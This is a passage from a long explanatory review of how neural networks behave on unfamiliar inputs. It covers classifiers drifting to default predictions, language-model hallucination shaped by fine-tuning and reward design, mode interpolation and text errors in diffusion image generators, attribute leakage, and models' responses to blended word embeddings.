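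It's less obvious why the biases should add up to the best constant. The researchers analysed a simplified network with two labels, +1 and −1, and a single bias, in its final layer. They proved that training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the borderline examples, the ones the network classifies correctly by the smallest margin. The bias approximates the constant if the borderline examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

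### Inputs that don't bring out the default

Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters in a calculated way to make a network err, can keep the signals inside the network strong. When Kang, Setlur and colleagues altered handwritten digits this way, the OOD score rose, but the signals got stronger and the network's predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest that the alterations push the activity towards the patterns that the weights respond to.

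The same thing can happen without an attacker. The age-estimating network drifted towards its default on blurred faces, but it predicted higher and higher ages as the researchers added impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels). They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can contain something the network takes as strong evidence.

Later work on larger image models found that unfamiliar inputs do not always produce weaker signals. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured how much activity familiar and unfamiliar images produced just before the output layer in a range of ImageNet models. Natural photos of things outside ImageNet's categories often produced more activity than familiar photos did. Only artificial images such as noise tended to produce less. Müller and Hein point out that earlier reports of weaker activity came mostly from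 simple networks that had been trained for unusually long.

This doesn't quite refute the 2023 mechanism, which depends on how much of the activity gets through the next layer's weights. Strong activity can still have a pattern that those weights mostly block. But it does mean that the activity's raw strength is a poor guide to whether an image is familiar. Researchers haven't settled the matter, since *DAVIS* (2026) still describes weaker and more uniform activity as the usual response to unfamiliar images.

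Müller and Hein's tests also show how incomplete the drift toward the default is. For each of 44 ImageNet models, they set a threshold on the top probability so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 53% of unfamiliar images also passed, ranging from 27% for the best model to 72% for the worst. Hardly any would have passed if the models had given the default answer, which is about 0.1% for each of a thousand roughly equal categories. Some of the images meant to be unfamiliar showed familiar objects, which inflates these figures, but on NINCO, a test set without such images, 29% still passed for even the best model.

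### Drifting, diverging or staying confident

These defaults seem to conflict with the straight-line extrapolation of small ReLU networks, but Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding holds for a different kind of network. Softmax probabilities are bounded, normalization limits a network's activity, and an unfamiliar input with many dimensions may leave little besides the biases to determine the output. A network that predicts an unbounded number from one or two inputs, without normalization, has none of these restraints, so its predictions diverge.

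One of their experiments shows both outcomes. They trained 15 GELU networks of various sizes on x². Fourteen diverged on both sides, but the other ended up with only positive input weights. For large negative inputs, the outputs of all its neurons therefore went to zero, leaving only the final bias.

A network whose output levels off hasn't necessarily reached the optimal constant, though. Ziomek and colleagues proved an upper bound on the output of normalized networks, but the bound doesn't determine where below it the output settles.

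How an input is unfamiliar also matters. The theorem by Hein and colleagues about near-certain ReLU classifiers concerns inputs multiplied by larger and larger numbers, which strengthens whatever signal they produce. The drift towards a default typically involves inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar patterns. This distinction resolves much of the conflict but not all of it, because the confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network stayed far above its 10% default even on unscaled random noise.

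Rocha and colleagues suggest that falling back on a constant may be more dangerous. If a model values a 2,000-square-metre mansion at minus four million dollars, someone will notice. If it instead answers with the average price of the houses in its training data, the figure looks reasonable and may go into a report unchecked.

### When the default happens to be right

Models that read a whole table at once may give default answers for a different reason. TabPFN and TabICL receive a table of labelled rows together with a new row, and predict the new row's label without further training. They rely on attention, which weights each labelled row by its relevance to the new one. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified one-layer version in *When to Trust a PFN*. When a new row is so unusual that no labelled row is more relevant than any other, the weights even out and this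 simplified model averages over the whole table, so every such row gets the same prediction.

The model's accuracy on these rows is then the share for which the constant label is correct. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with income data in which women have high incomes less often than the training population does. Always predicting "low income" for women can be more accurate than the model's normal predictions. In another data set, the model predicts forest type, and the unfamiliar rows come from elevations where subalpine species dominate. A default that gives every forest type almost the same probability does badly there.

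Nguyen and colleagues treat this single constant as the end point of a trend, a point that real data rarely reaches. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN version 2.5 on tables derived from school mathematics problems, with correct answers beyond the range of those in the labelled rows. The predictions followed the answers upwards rather than moving towards a constant, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average of the test answers. Only 7.8% of the predictions were exactly right, and in 70 of the 100 families of problems none were, so the model had evidently picked up the upward trend without the formula behind it.

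### Making caution the default

Because the loss determines the optimal constant, a designer can choose a loss whose constant is harmless. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a game in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each of the eleven choices, and a program picked the choice with the highest prediction. Without looking at the picture, any given label is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

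0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

and abstaining is better. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the predicted rewards approached these values and the program abstained more often.

An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were. "Abstain" was never the correct label in its training data, so its optimal constant gives that option no probability. On CIFAR-10 and three other data sets, the classifier and the reward predictor earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became less familiar. The researchers wanted to show that the choice of loss matters, and they expected specialized methods for abstaining to do even better.

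### What language models fall back on

A language model typically gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Some of these examples inevitably involve facts the base model doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that these unfamiliar examples determine what the finished model does when it doesn't know the answer to a user's question.

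If a fine-tuning question concerns a famous film, the model can learn to give the correct answer by drawing on what it already knows. If the film is obscure, it has little to draw on, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The paper calls the result a "blind guess" and defines it as

P_unf = argmin_P Σ_{i unfamiliar} L(P, s_i),

where s_i is the target answer or the reward rule for example i. This is the optimal constant solution again, except that the sum includes only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

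The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. One experiment used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. Half of the fine-tuning questions were unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

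Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. B and C were each the correct answer to only 37.5% of the second model's fine-tuning questions, so its default matched the distribution of answers to the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions rather than to the whole set.

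Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They fine-tuned one model on the correct answers to all the questions. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For a third, they used the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity.

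As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second replied "I don't know" more often. The third said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. For a model to learn when to say "I don't know", its fine-tuning examples have to pair the phrase with questions that it can't answer. The right fine-tuning data for one model may therefore be wrong for another that knows more.

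### When guessing pays

Many developers also fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Under this training, the best blind guess is the answer that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is p, the average reward for answering is

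2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right and earns −1.75 on average. In one version of the experiment, abstaining earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was better. In the other version, abstaining earned 0, so answering was better than abstaining only if the model had a more than 60% chance of being right.

The reward for abstaining determined how the trained models handled unfamiliar questions. On unfamiliar MMLU questions, the model guessed more or less at random when abstaining earned −3 and increasingly abstained when it earned 0. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA, even though a blind guess at an open question is almost always wrong and so earns barely more than −3 on average. The models could easily have abstained in either version, because before reinforcement learning the researchers had trained them to do so about half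 the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA.

### Defaults in the model that gives the rewards

Checking every answer by hand is too slow for reinforcement learning, so developers often train a second language model, a reward model, to score the answers. The reward model may lack the facts too, so it also needs a default. In one test, Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct. It learned to give high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were true or false. When those training answers were all false, it learned to give low scores instead.

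Scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low. If a reward model gives a high score to a made-up birthplace, reinforcement learning teaches the model being trained to make up more of them. The researchers therefore wanted a reward model that would give low scores to answers it couldn't evaluate. They built one on Llama 2 7B and trained it on answers that Llama 2 7B had written. Both models had the same gaps in knowledge, so the answers that the reward model couldn't evaluate were mostly wrong and had low scores in the training data. For comparison, the researchers trained another reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which could supply facts that Llama 2 couldn't.

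They used both reward models to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of films and books. FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into separate claims and checks each one, gave these shares of true claims:

| Training method | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus the reward model trained on GPT-3.5 answers | 53% | 54% |
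| Plus the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious version produced about as many true claims as the other reinforcement-learning version but far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model trained only on example texts described a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The cautious version described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but closer to the truth. FActScore had also supplied the scores for training both reward models, so part of the two reinforcement-learning versions' gain over plain fine-tuning may come from learning what FActScore accepts. That can't easily explain the gap between those two versions, since it applies to both.

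### What newer work adds

The 2024 experiments mostly concern questions that the model can't answer, but unfamiliar fine-tuning examples can also cause errors on questions that it used to answer correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which models learned new facts more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew. Once a model had learned the new facts, it could hallucinate more about facts it already knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them only later.

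*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) studies this side effect in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen 2.5. They have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so they are hardly larger than the model in the 2024 experiments. Each was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it already knew, either alone or mixed with 8,000 it didn't. The test questions covered other facts the model had known well before fine-tuning, so a new error meant that fine-tuning had done damage. The main trends were the same in all three models.

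In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a widely used commercial model from Anthropic. They found a circuit, a group of connected internal components, that makes the model decline to answer by default. When a question mentions a person or thing that the model recognizes, other components suppress this circuit and the model answers. This mechanism differs from the one in image classifiers because a strong recognition signal has to switch the default off.

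That switch can go wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example. His name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the facts needed to answer a question about him, and the model may then invent them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than such partly familiar ones, which are common in practice.

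## How image generators produce mixtures that were never in the data

An image generator has to produce many different pictures, so it can't return one default answer. Its faulty pictures often combine things that never occur together in its training images, such as a hand with seven fingers. Most research on why this happens concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

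### From noise to a picture

Training starts by ruining real images. A program takes an image x_0 and adds random noise in up to T steps, often 1,000, shrinking the image a little each time until nothing recognizable remains. The steps combine into one formula, so the program can jump straight to any step t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction.

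To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network which part is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. At any step it can also remove all the predicted noise at once, which gives the network's current estimate of the finished picture:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. Under squared error the best estimate is an average, just as it was for the age-estimating network. If a very noisy image could still become a cat or a dog, the best estimate of the finished picture is a blend of cats and dogs. This does no harm early on, because later steps can still settle on one animal. The trouble starts when a blend survives to the last step.

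The predicted noise, divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t), estimates the score function of the noisy data. The score function of a distribution p(x) is the gradient of ln p(x), so it points in the direction in which probability increases fastest, and its length is the rate at which ln p(x) increases in that direction. Removing noise therefore moves an image towards more probable images.

### A jump that a smooth network blurs

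Suppose that each "picture" is a single number. Half of the training numbers cluster around −0.5 and half around +0.5, and each cluster has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.05. For one cluster with centre μ and spread σ, the score is (μ − x)/σ², which always points to the centre. For two clusters it is the average of the two pulls, weighted by how likely x is to have come from each, and this works out as

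score(x) = (0.5 · tanh(200x) − x) / 0.0025.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. The factor 200 makes nearly all of that rise happen within about 0.01 of the midpoint. The score is 160 at x = 0.1, a strong push to the right, and −160 at x = −0.1, an equally strong push to the left.

A network tends to learn a gentler version of such a jump. As an illustration, replace tanh(200x) with tanh(20x):

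| x | True score | Blurred score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 189 | 35 |
| 0.02 | 192 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 153 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions nearly agree at x = 0.1, and both are zero at the cluster's centre. But close to the midpoint the blurred push is several times too weak, so a sample that is there during the last steps may not reach either cluster before the process ends. It then stops at a value such as 0.03, which the training data would practically never contain, since only about one real data point in a billion lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

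That emptiness also makes the jump hard to learn. With little noise, hardly any training examples fall between the clusters, so the loss barely depends on what the network computes there. With a lot of noise, examples do fall there, but the true score no longer jumps. Ignoring the shrinking, noise with a spread of 0.2 reduces the score at x = 0.1 from 160 to about 7. With a spread of 0.5, the two clusters merge into a single hump.

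### Samples between the clusters

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this blurring causes many of the impossible pictures. The paper defines a hallucination as a sample x with q(x) < ε, where q is the real data distribution and ε is a threshold at or very near zero. Mode interpolation occurs when two samples x and y are both possible but the model generates a mixture of them, θx + (1 − θ)y, that is not possible.

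In the simplest test, researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a spread of 0.05. They then generated 100 million new numbers, enough to see rare errors. Some landed between neighbouring clusters, where the training set had no examples. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed in the wider gap. More training data and more denoising steps also reduced the number of errors.

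They then arranged 25 clusters in a square grid and trained on 100,000 points. The stray samples lay along the lines between nearest neighbours. To check that this pattern didn't depend on the axes, they rotated the grid by 45 degrees into a diamond. The lines of stray samples rotated with it, and none connected clusters now side by side horizontally, since these were no longer nearest neighbours.

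Such errors are rare when the data is this simple. In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) counted 250 errors in 100,000 samples in one dimension and 1,627 in two dimensions. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 and 1,200 per 100,000 in similar tests. The papers used different clusters and cut-offs, so only the rough scale is comparable.

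Experiments that change the score give evidence that smoothing is responsible. Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the true score of the clusters, which has a known formula, and no samples landed between clusters. Bhosale and colleagues made the learned score smoother by penalizing large weights in one experiment and using less training data in another. Both changes put more samples between the clusters.

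### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No shape appeared twice in a training image, but about 5% of the images the model generated contained the same shape twice.

Averaging two training images pixel by pixel would produce two grey squares instead of two clear ones, so Aithal and colleagues looked for interpolation in the network's internal representation. They plotted the activity in its narrowest layer in two dimensions, using a method called t-SNE. Images with one square at the top formed one region, images with one square at the bottom formed another, and images with both lay in between.

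They regard this as confirmation, but it's weaker evidence than the cluster experiments. Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can misrepresent which points lie between others, as Balestriero and colleagues had shown with the corners of a cube. An image with both squares also shares features with each of the other two groups, so one might expect it to land between them however the network produced it.

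Image generators are known for drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. One common explanation is that hands in ordinary photos are small and partly hidden, for instance behind a cup. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photos of hands against a white background, from a collection covering 190 people. It still drew hands with missing fingers or with six to eight fingers, so hidden fingers can't be the whole explanation. The researchers inferred mode interpolation from the hands' resemblance to the repeated shapes, but didn't measure it directly.

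Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues later pointed out that some mixtures of hands are desirable, since a skin tone between two in the training data is realistic, though a finger halfway between two positions may not be.

### Detecting a sample that hasn't settled

A sample between clusters keeps changing late in the process because a small movement near the midpoint can switch the estimated finished picture x̂_0 from one cluster towards the other. A sample close to a cluster has a stable estimate. Aithal and colleagues use this difference to detect samples between clusters. They compute the variance of x̂_0 over a range of steps and discard any sample whose variance exceeds a threshold.

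| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For hands, the researchers labelled about 130 generated images themselves, so those percentages are imprecise. Even with the better figures, a filter discards many good pictures. If 5% of shape images are hallucinations, a filter that removes 95% of them and 5% of the good images will discard equal numbers of each.

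Aithal and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of steps matters a great deal. They used the last 15 steps for the line of clusters. For shapes, they used steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, because the picture had usually settled by step 700.

In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) got much poorer results from the same detector, even after searching for good settings. Discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance removed 12% and 18% of the hallucinations in two shape collections and 9% in images of hands, while discarding images at random would remove about 10%. Their sampler took as few as 25 steps, which may explain some of the difference because it left fewer steps over which to measure variance.

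Undetected hallucinations can accumulate if people train new models on generated images. When Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, the share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially. On the grid, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one by the 20th generation. Filtering each generation's output by variance slowed the decline more than discarding samples at random did.

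### Clear letters in impossible words

Generated pictures of signs often contain sharp, well-formed letters that don't spell words. A blurred jump doesn't obviously explain this, because only the combination of letters is wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* that the network generates each symbol mostly from the pixels in that symbol's part of the image.

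Researchers trained models on pictures of 8 or 16 brackets in a row, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. If one bracket is hidden, the others determine which way it faces. If two or more are hidden, the visible ones don't help predict any single hidden bracket. The models soon drew clean brackets, but only about half of the rows followed the rule, the rate expected by chance. The 8-bracket model eventually memorized its training images and still broke the rule in 25% of its pictures, while the 16-bracket model never did better than chance.

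Another set of pictures showed four handwritten digits, with the top two adding up to the same number as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. There are 670 such combinations, and the researchers kept 200 of them out of training. After long training, a transformer-based model produced matching sums in about 90% of its pictures, while a U-Net, an older design, did so in 20.6%. Random digits would match 6.7% of the time. But nearly all the correct pictures from both models repeated combinations from the training set, and correct new combinations appeared in less than 0.5% of the pictures.

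To see what the networks relied on, Lu and colleagues measured how much the output for one digit changed when they changed the noisy input pixels. Their local dependency ratio is

LDR = (squared sensitivity to the digit's own area) / (squared sensitivity to the whole image).

A ratio of 1 means the rest of the image has no influence. The ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout the U-Net's training. In the transformer, it started high and fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as the sums became correct. Both designs can in principle use the whole image, so the architecture didn't force them to work locally.

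Lu and colleagues traced the habit to training itself, at least in a simplified case. If every symbol is equally common and every pair of symbols is independent, knowing one symbol doesn't help to predict another. They proved that a small two-layer ReLU network then starts by learning each symbol separately. Once it does so exactly, training doesn't move it towards using the other symbols. Real spelling doesn't meet these conditions, since q is nearly always followed by u. Even so, models trained on pictures of 1,000 English words or 1,000 Chinese characters first assembled letters or strokes into nonsense and later memorized the training set. Lu and colleagues also found high ratios when two large public models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew text.

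This account could also apply to the repeated shapes and extra fingers. A network that generates each part of an image with too little regard to the other parts can draw a proper square at the top and another at the bottom, or one finger too many on a hand. The experiments by Aithal and colleagues don't rule this out. The two explanations may be compatible, because ignoring distant pixels is one way a network can produce a score that is too smooth in some directions. However, local generation can't explain the results for the one-dimensional clusters, where there is only one number to generate.

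### Why random steps help

The same trained network can hallucinate more or less depending on the procedure used to generate the image. The original procedure, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. An alternative, DDIM, leaves this noise out, so the starting noise completely determines the picture. DDIM is popular because it can skip steps and finish in, say, 50 instead of 1,000.

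Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, analysed both procedures on well-separated clusters. A sample first moves quickly towards the line segment between its two nearest clusters. After that it moves along the segment. With two equal clusters, the midpoint is an unstable balance point, like the top of a hill, and the strength with which it pushes samples away depends on

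λ = ℓ² / (4σ̃²) − 1,

where ℓ is the distance between the clusters and σ̃ is their spread with the remaining noise included. In the example with clusters at −0.5 and +0.5, λ is zero when σ̃ is 0.5 and rises to 99 when the noise is gone and σ̃ is 0.05.

A push that starts so late may not have enough time to move a sample away from the midpoint. Under DDIM, a sample exactly at the midpoint stays there, and the time a nearby sample needs to escape grows logarithmically as its starting distance from the midpoint shrinks. Under DDPM, fresh noise keeps moving samples away from the midpoint to where the push is stronger. Ashiq and colleagues proved a bound on the probability that a DDPM sample ends near the midpoint, and this bound becomes very small under their assumptions.

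They tested this by generating 100,000 samples from a 25-cluster grid with each method, and DDIM left more samples between clusters. This happened even when DDIM took as many steps as DDPM, so step-skipping doesn't explain the difference. In another experiment, they placed samples near the midpoint with nine DDIM steps left. Those that started within 15% of the segment's length from the midpoint stayed stuck under DDIM, while many escaped under DDPM. Adding a few random steps to DDIM also freed samples.

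Ashiq and colleagues derived their main results for the exact score and conclude that mode interpolation doesn't require smoothing by the network. That seems to conflict with the test in which Aithal and colleagues used the true score and saw no interpolation. But Ashiq and colleagues also note that both procedures produce the same distribution of samples when the score is exact. So DDIM with perfect steps would leave hardly any samples between clusters, where there is hardly any data. The theory from Ashiq and colleagues explains how a sample near the midpoint gets stuck, but errors in the learned score are probably still why so many samples end up there in practice.

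### Sharpening the score

If the learned score is too smooth, one remedy is to sharpen it while the program generates a picture. Chandran and colleagues borrow a method for sharpening peaks in a curve, which subtracts a multiple of the curve's second derivative:

sharpened score = score − α · (second derivative of the score).

The second derivative is large on either side of the jump and close to zero near the clusters, so the correction acts mainly where the network has blurred the score. It reduced stray samples from 250 to 28 per 100,000 in one dimension, and from 1,627 to 365 on a two-dimensional grid.

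The correction worked less well on pictures of shapes. The share with repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank, noisy images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good images stayed at 92%. The correction evidently moved samples away from one kind of error without turning them into valid pictures. It also needs extra runs of the network, six more per corrected step in the image experiment, and is sensitive to α and other settings.

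Dynamic Guidance, the method by Triaridis and colleagues, sharpens the score only in chosen directions. At each step, a second network classifies the half-finished image, and the program pushes the image towards the class that currently looks most likely. In one dataset, for example, each image contained only triangles, only squares or only pentagons, and these shapes were the classes. Pushing towards one class removes images that mix shapes but doesn't change where the shapes are placed.

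This reduced hallucinations by 74% and 73% in two shape collections and by 45% in images of hands. Ordinary guidance, which fixes the class at the start, reduced them by 11% in the first shape collection and 18% in hands, but increased them by 2% in the second shape collection. It can force a picture towards a class that doesn't suit the starting noise, and the large corrections this requires can overshoot.

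Triaridis and colleagues adapted the idea for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates pictures from text. A prompt such as "a horse in a field" doesn't specify what the horse is doing, and the model may combine legs from more than one pose. The researchers therefore used a language model to write more specific versions, such as a horse galloping or lying down. Partway through generation, a vision-language model picked the version that best matched the emerging picture, and the program continued with that prompt. Eighteen people judged the pictures and found hallucinations in 45.3% of them, down from 52.7%. The gain is modest and the model is old, but the rate fell for every participant.

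Dynamic Guidance also makes the generated images less varied. On ImageNet, recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.61 to 0.52, while precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.53 to 0.77. Classes that the classifier recognizes easily appeared too often.

Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. They add a penalty when the score varies too gently, and they increase it for the less noisy steps, where the true score is sharpest. They tested it on models that generate pixels directly and on latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version that a decoder turns into a picture. The hallucination rates were:

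| Images | Pixel model | With penalty | Latent model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |

A chessboard counted as a hallucination if the position broke the rules of chess. The penalty helped in every case, but unevenly, and much less in latent models, the type Stable Diffusion uses. A separate comparison in the paper lists the uncorrected pixel model's rate on hands as 11% instead of 23.3%, so the size of that gain is uncertain. A penalty that is too strong makes the results worse, because it outweighs the loss that trains the network to remove noise.

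The theory behind the penalty is suggestive but incomplete. Bhosale and colleagues prove that at a distance δ from the real data, the model's probability density is at least

C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S limits the size of the score and L measures how fast it can change. A smooth score has a small L, which forces more probability into the gap. A sharper score lowers this minimum, but the actual density may still be well above it.

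They also criticize Dynamic Guidance for losing variety, citing its recall of 0.23 against 0.51 for their own latent model. That comparison is unfair because Triaridis and colleagues started from an unguided model with a recall of just 0.26 on the same kind of measure.

Another approach fills the gaps without changing the score. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied 13 autoencoders, the networks that compress images for latent diffusion. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in the compressed space, averaged the two and decoded the result. Autoencoders whose decoded averages were more realistic as a group tended to produce better pictures when a diffusion model was trained in their compressed space, with a correlation of about 0.85. So in a space that works well for diffusion, a sample that stops halfway between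 two images still decodes to a plausible picture.

This is some of the best evidence that interpolation matters in realistic image models, although it is only a correlation and the quality measure covers every kind of flaw. Keeping images far apart in the compressed space makes each one easier to reconstruct exactly but leaves empty regions between them. The autoencoders that reproduced images most faithfully tended to give worse generated pictures.

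### Prompts that name two things

A different kind of mixture occurs when a prompt names two objects with different attributes. Given "a red apple and a blue cup", a model may draw a red cup. Researchers call this attribute leakage.

In a text-to-image model, an encoder first turns the words of the prompt into embeddings. Attention then computes how relevant each word is to each patch of the picture, and softmax turns these scores into weights. Each patch receives a weighted average of the information from the words. If a patch of a cup that should be blue scores "blue" at 3 and "red" at 1, the weights are 88% and 12%, ignoring the other words. With scores of 2 and 1.8, they are 55% and 45%. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so the patch always receives some of the wrong colour. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) attributes leakage between objects to this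 soft weighting, because nothing in attention reserves a word for one object.

The link between colour and object can also be lost earlier, when the prompt is encoded. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) presents a method that improves pictures of rare concepts, but attributes still leak from one object to another when a prompt contains several. The paper traces this to CLIP, a widely used text encoder that often fails to preserve which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP can't be the only cause, because FLUX.1 takes its individual word embeddings from a different encoder, T5, and has the same problem.

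In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for the causes of leakage and other errors inside FLUX.1. They replaced parts of the network with a close approximation made of separate features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a colour. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. They inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 maps of how features influence one another, keeping those that suggested a testable explanation. To test an explanation, they strengthened or weakened the features involved and checked whether the finished picture changed. This kind of exploratory search can find possible causes of leakage, but it can't measure how often each one produces it.

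Leakage can also move an attribute to an object that the prompt doesn't name. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), researchers had a diffusion model reconstruct a picture of a table and a clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square forms appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. The distortion disappeared without the word "square", so poor reconstruction in general didn't cause it. On natural images, the tendency to attach an attribute to the wrong object was strongest at the noisy steps around 800, which earlier work recommended for judging attributes accurately.

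Leakage differs from mode interpolation, though it can look like interpolation between two concepts. Mode interpolation can produce a hand with seven fingers, which is practically impossible under any prompt. Leakage can produce a red cup beside an apple, an ordinary picture that may well appear in the training data and is improbable only given this prompt. Triaridis and colleagues make the same distinction, separating failures to follow a prompt from impossible pictures that can arise even when the model follows it. For video, *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates errors to which the model assigns a low probability, such as mode interpolation, from errors to which it assigns a high one.

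In both mechanisms, the network computes a weighted average where the task calls for a choice. In mode interpolation, the average is over possible pictures and causes errors when the score is too smooth to single one out. Leakage comes from averaging over the words of the prompt, which can give a patch the wrong colour even if the score is perfectly sharp.

Timing doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. Mode interpolation between simple clusters arises in the last steps, but the repeated shapes were unstable at steps 850 to 700, about as early as the errors with the table and clock. The remedies should differ, though. Sharpening the score might turn a half-red, half-blue cup into a cup of a single colour, but it wouldn't determine which colour the cup gets.

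## How language and vision models find meaning in inputs that have none

An image generator can produce a mixture that its training data never contained. Researchers have also given models inputs that no training set contains, such as a word halfway between two real words or a picture of pure noise. The models respond in a surprisingly orderly way, but some of that order may come from the tools researchers use to look for it.

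### A word between apples and bananas

A language model normally looks up each token's embedding in a table, so it only receives embeddings from that table. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, researchers instead mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and put the result into a sentence in place of a word. If embeddings had only three numbers, with apples at (2, 0, 4) and bananas at (0, 2, 4), the halfway mixture would be (1, 1, 4). When the researchers asked the models to repeat the mixed word, every likely answer was related to apples or bananas, so the mixture wasn't the embedding of some third word.

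They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Phi 3. When asked whether the mixture was red, the models shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as it went from apples to bananas. When asked whether it was a fruit, Llama 3 answered "yes" at every point. When asked for its most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 answered green partway along, although apples are usually red and bananas yellow. Llama 2 and Phi 3 didn't show this effect.

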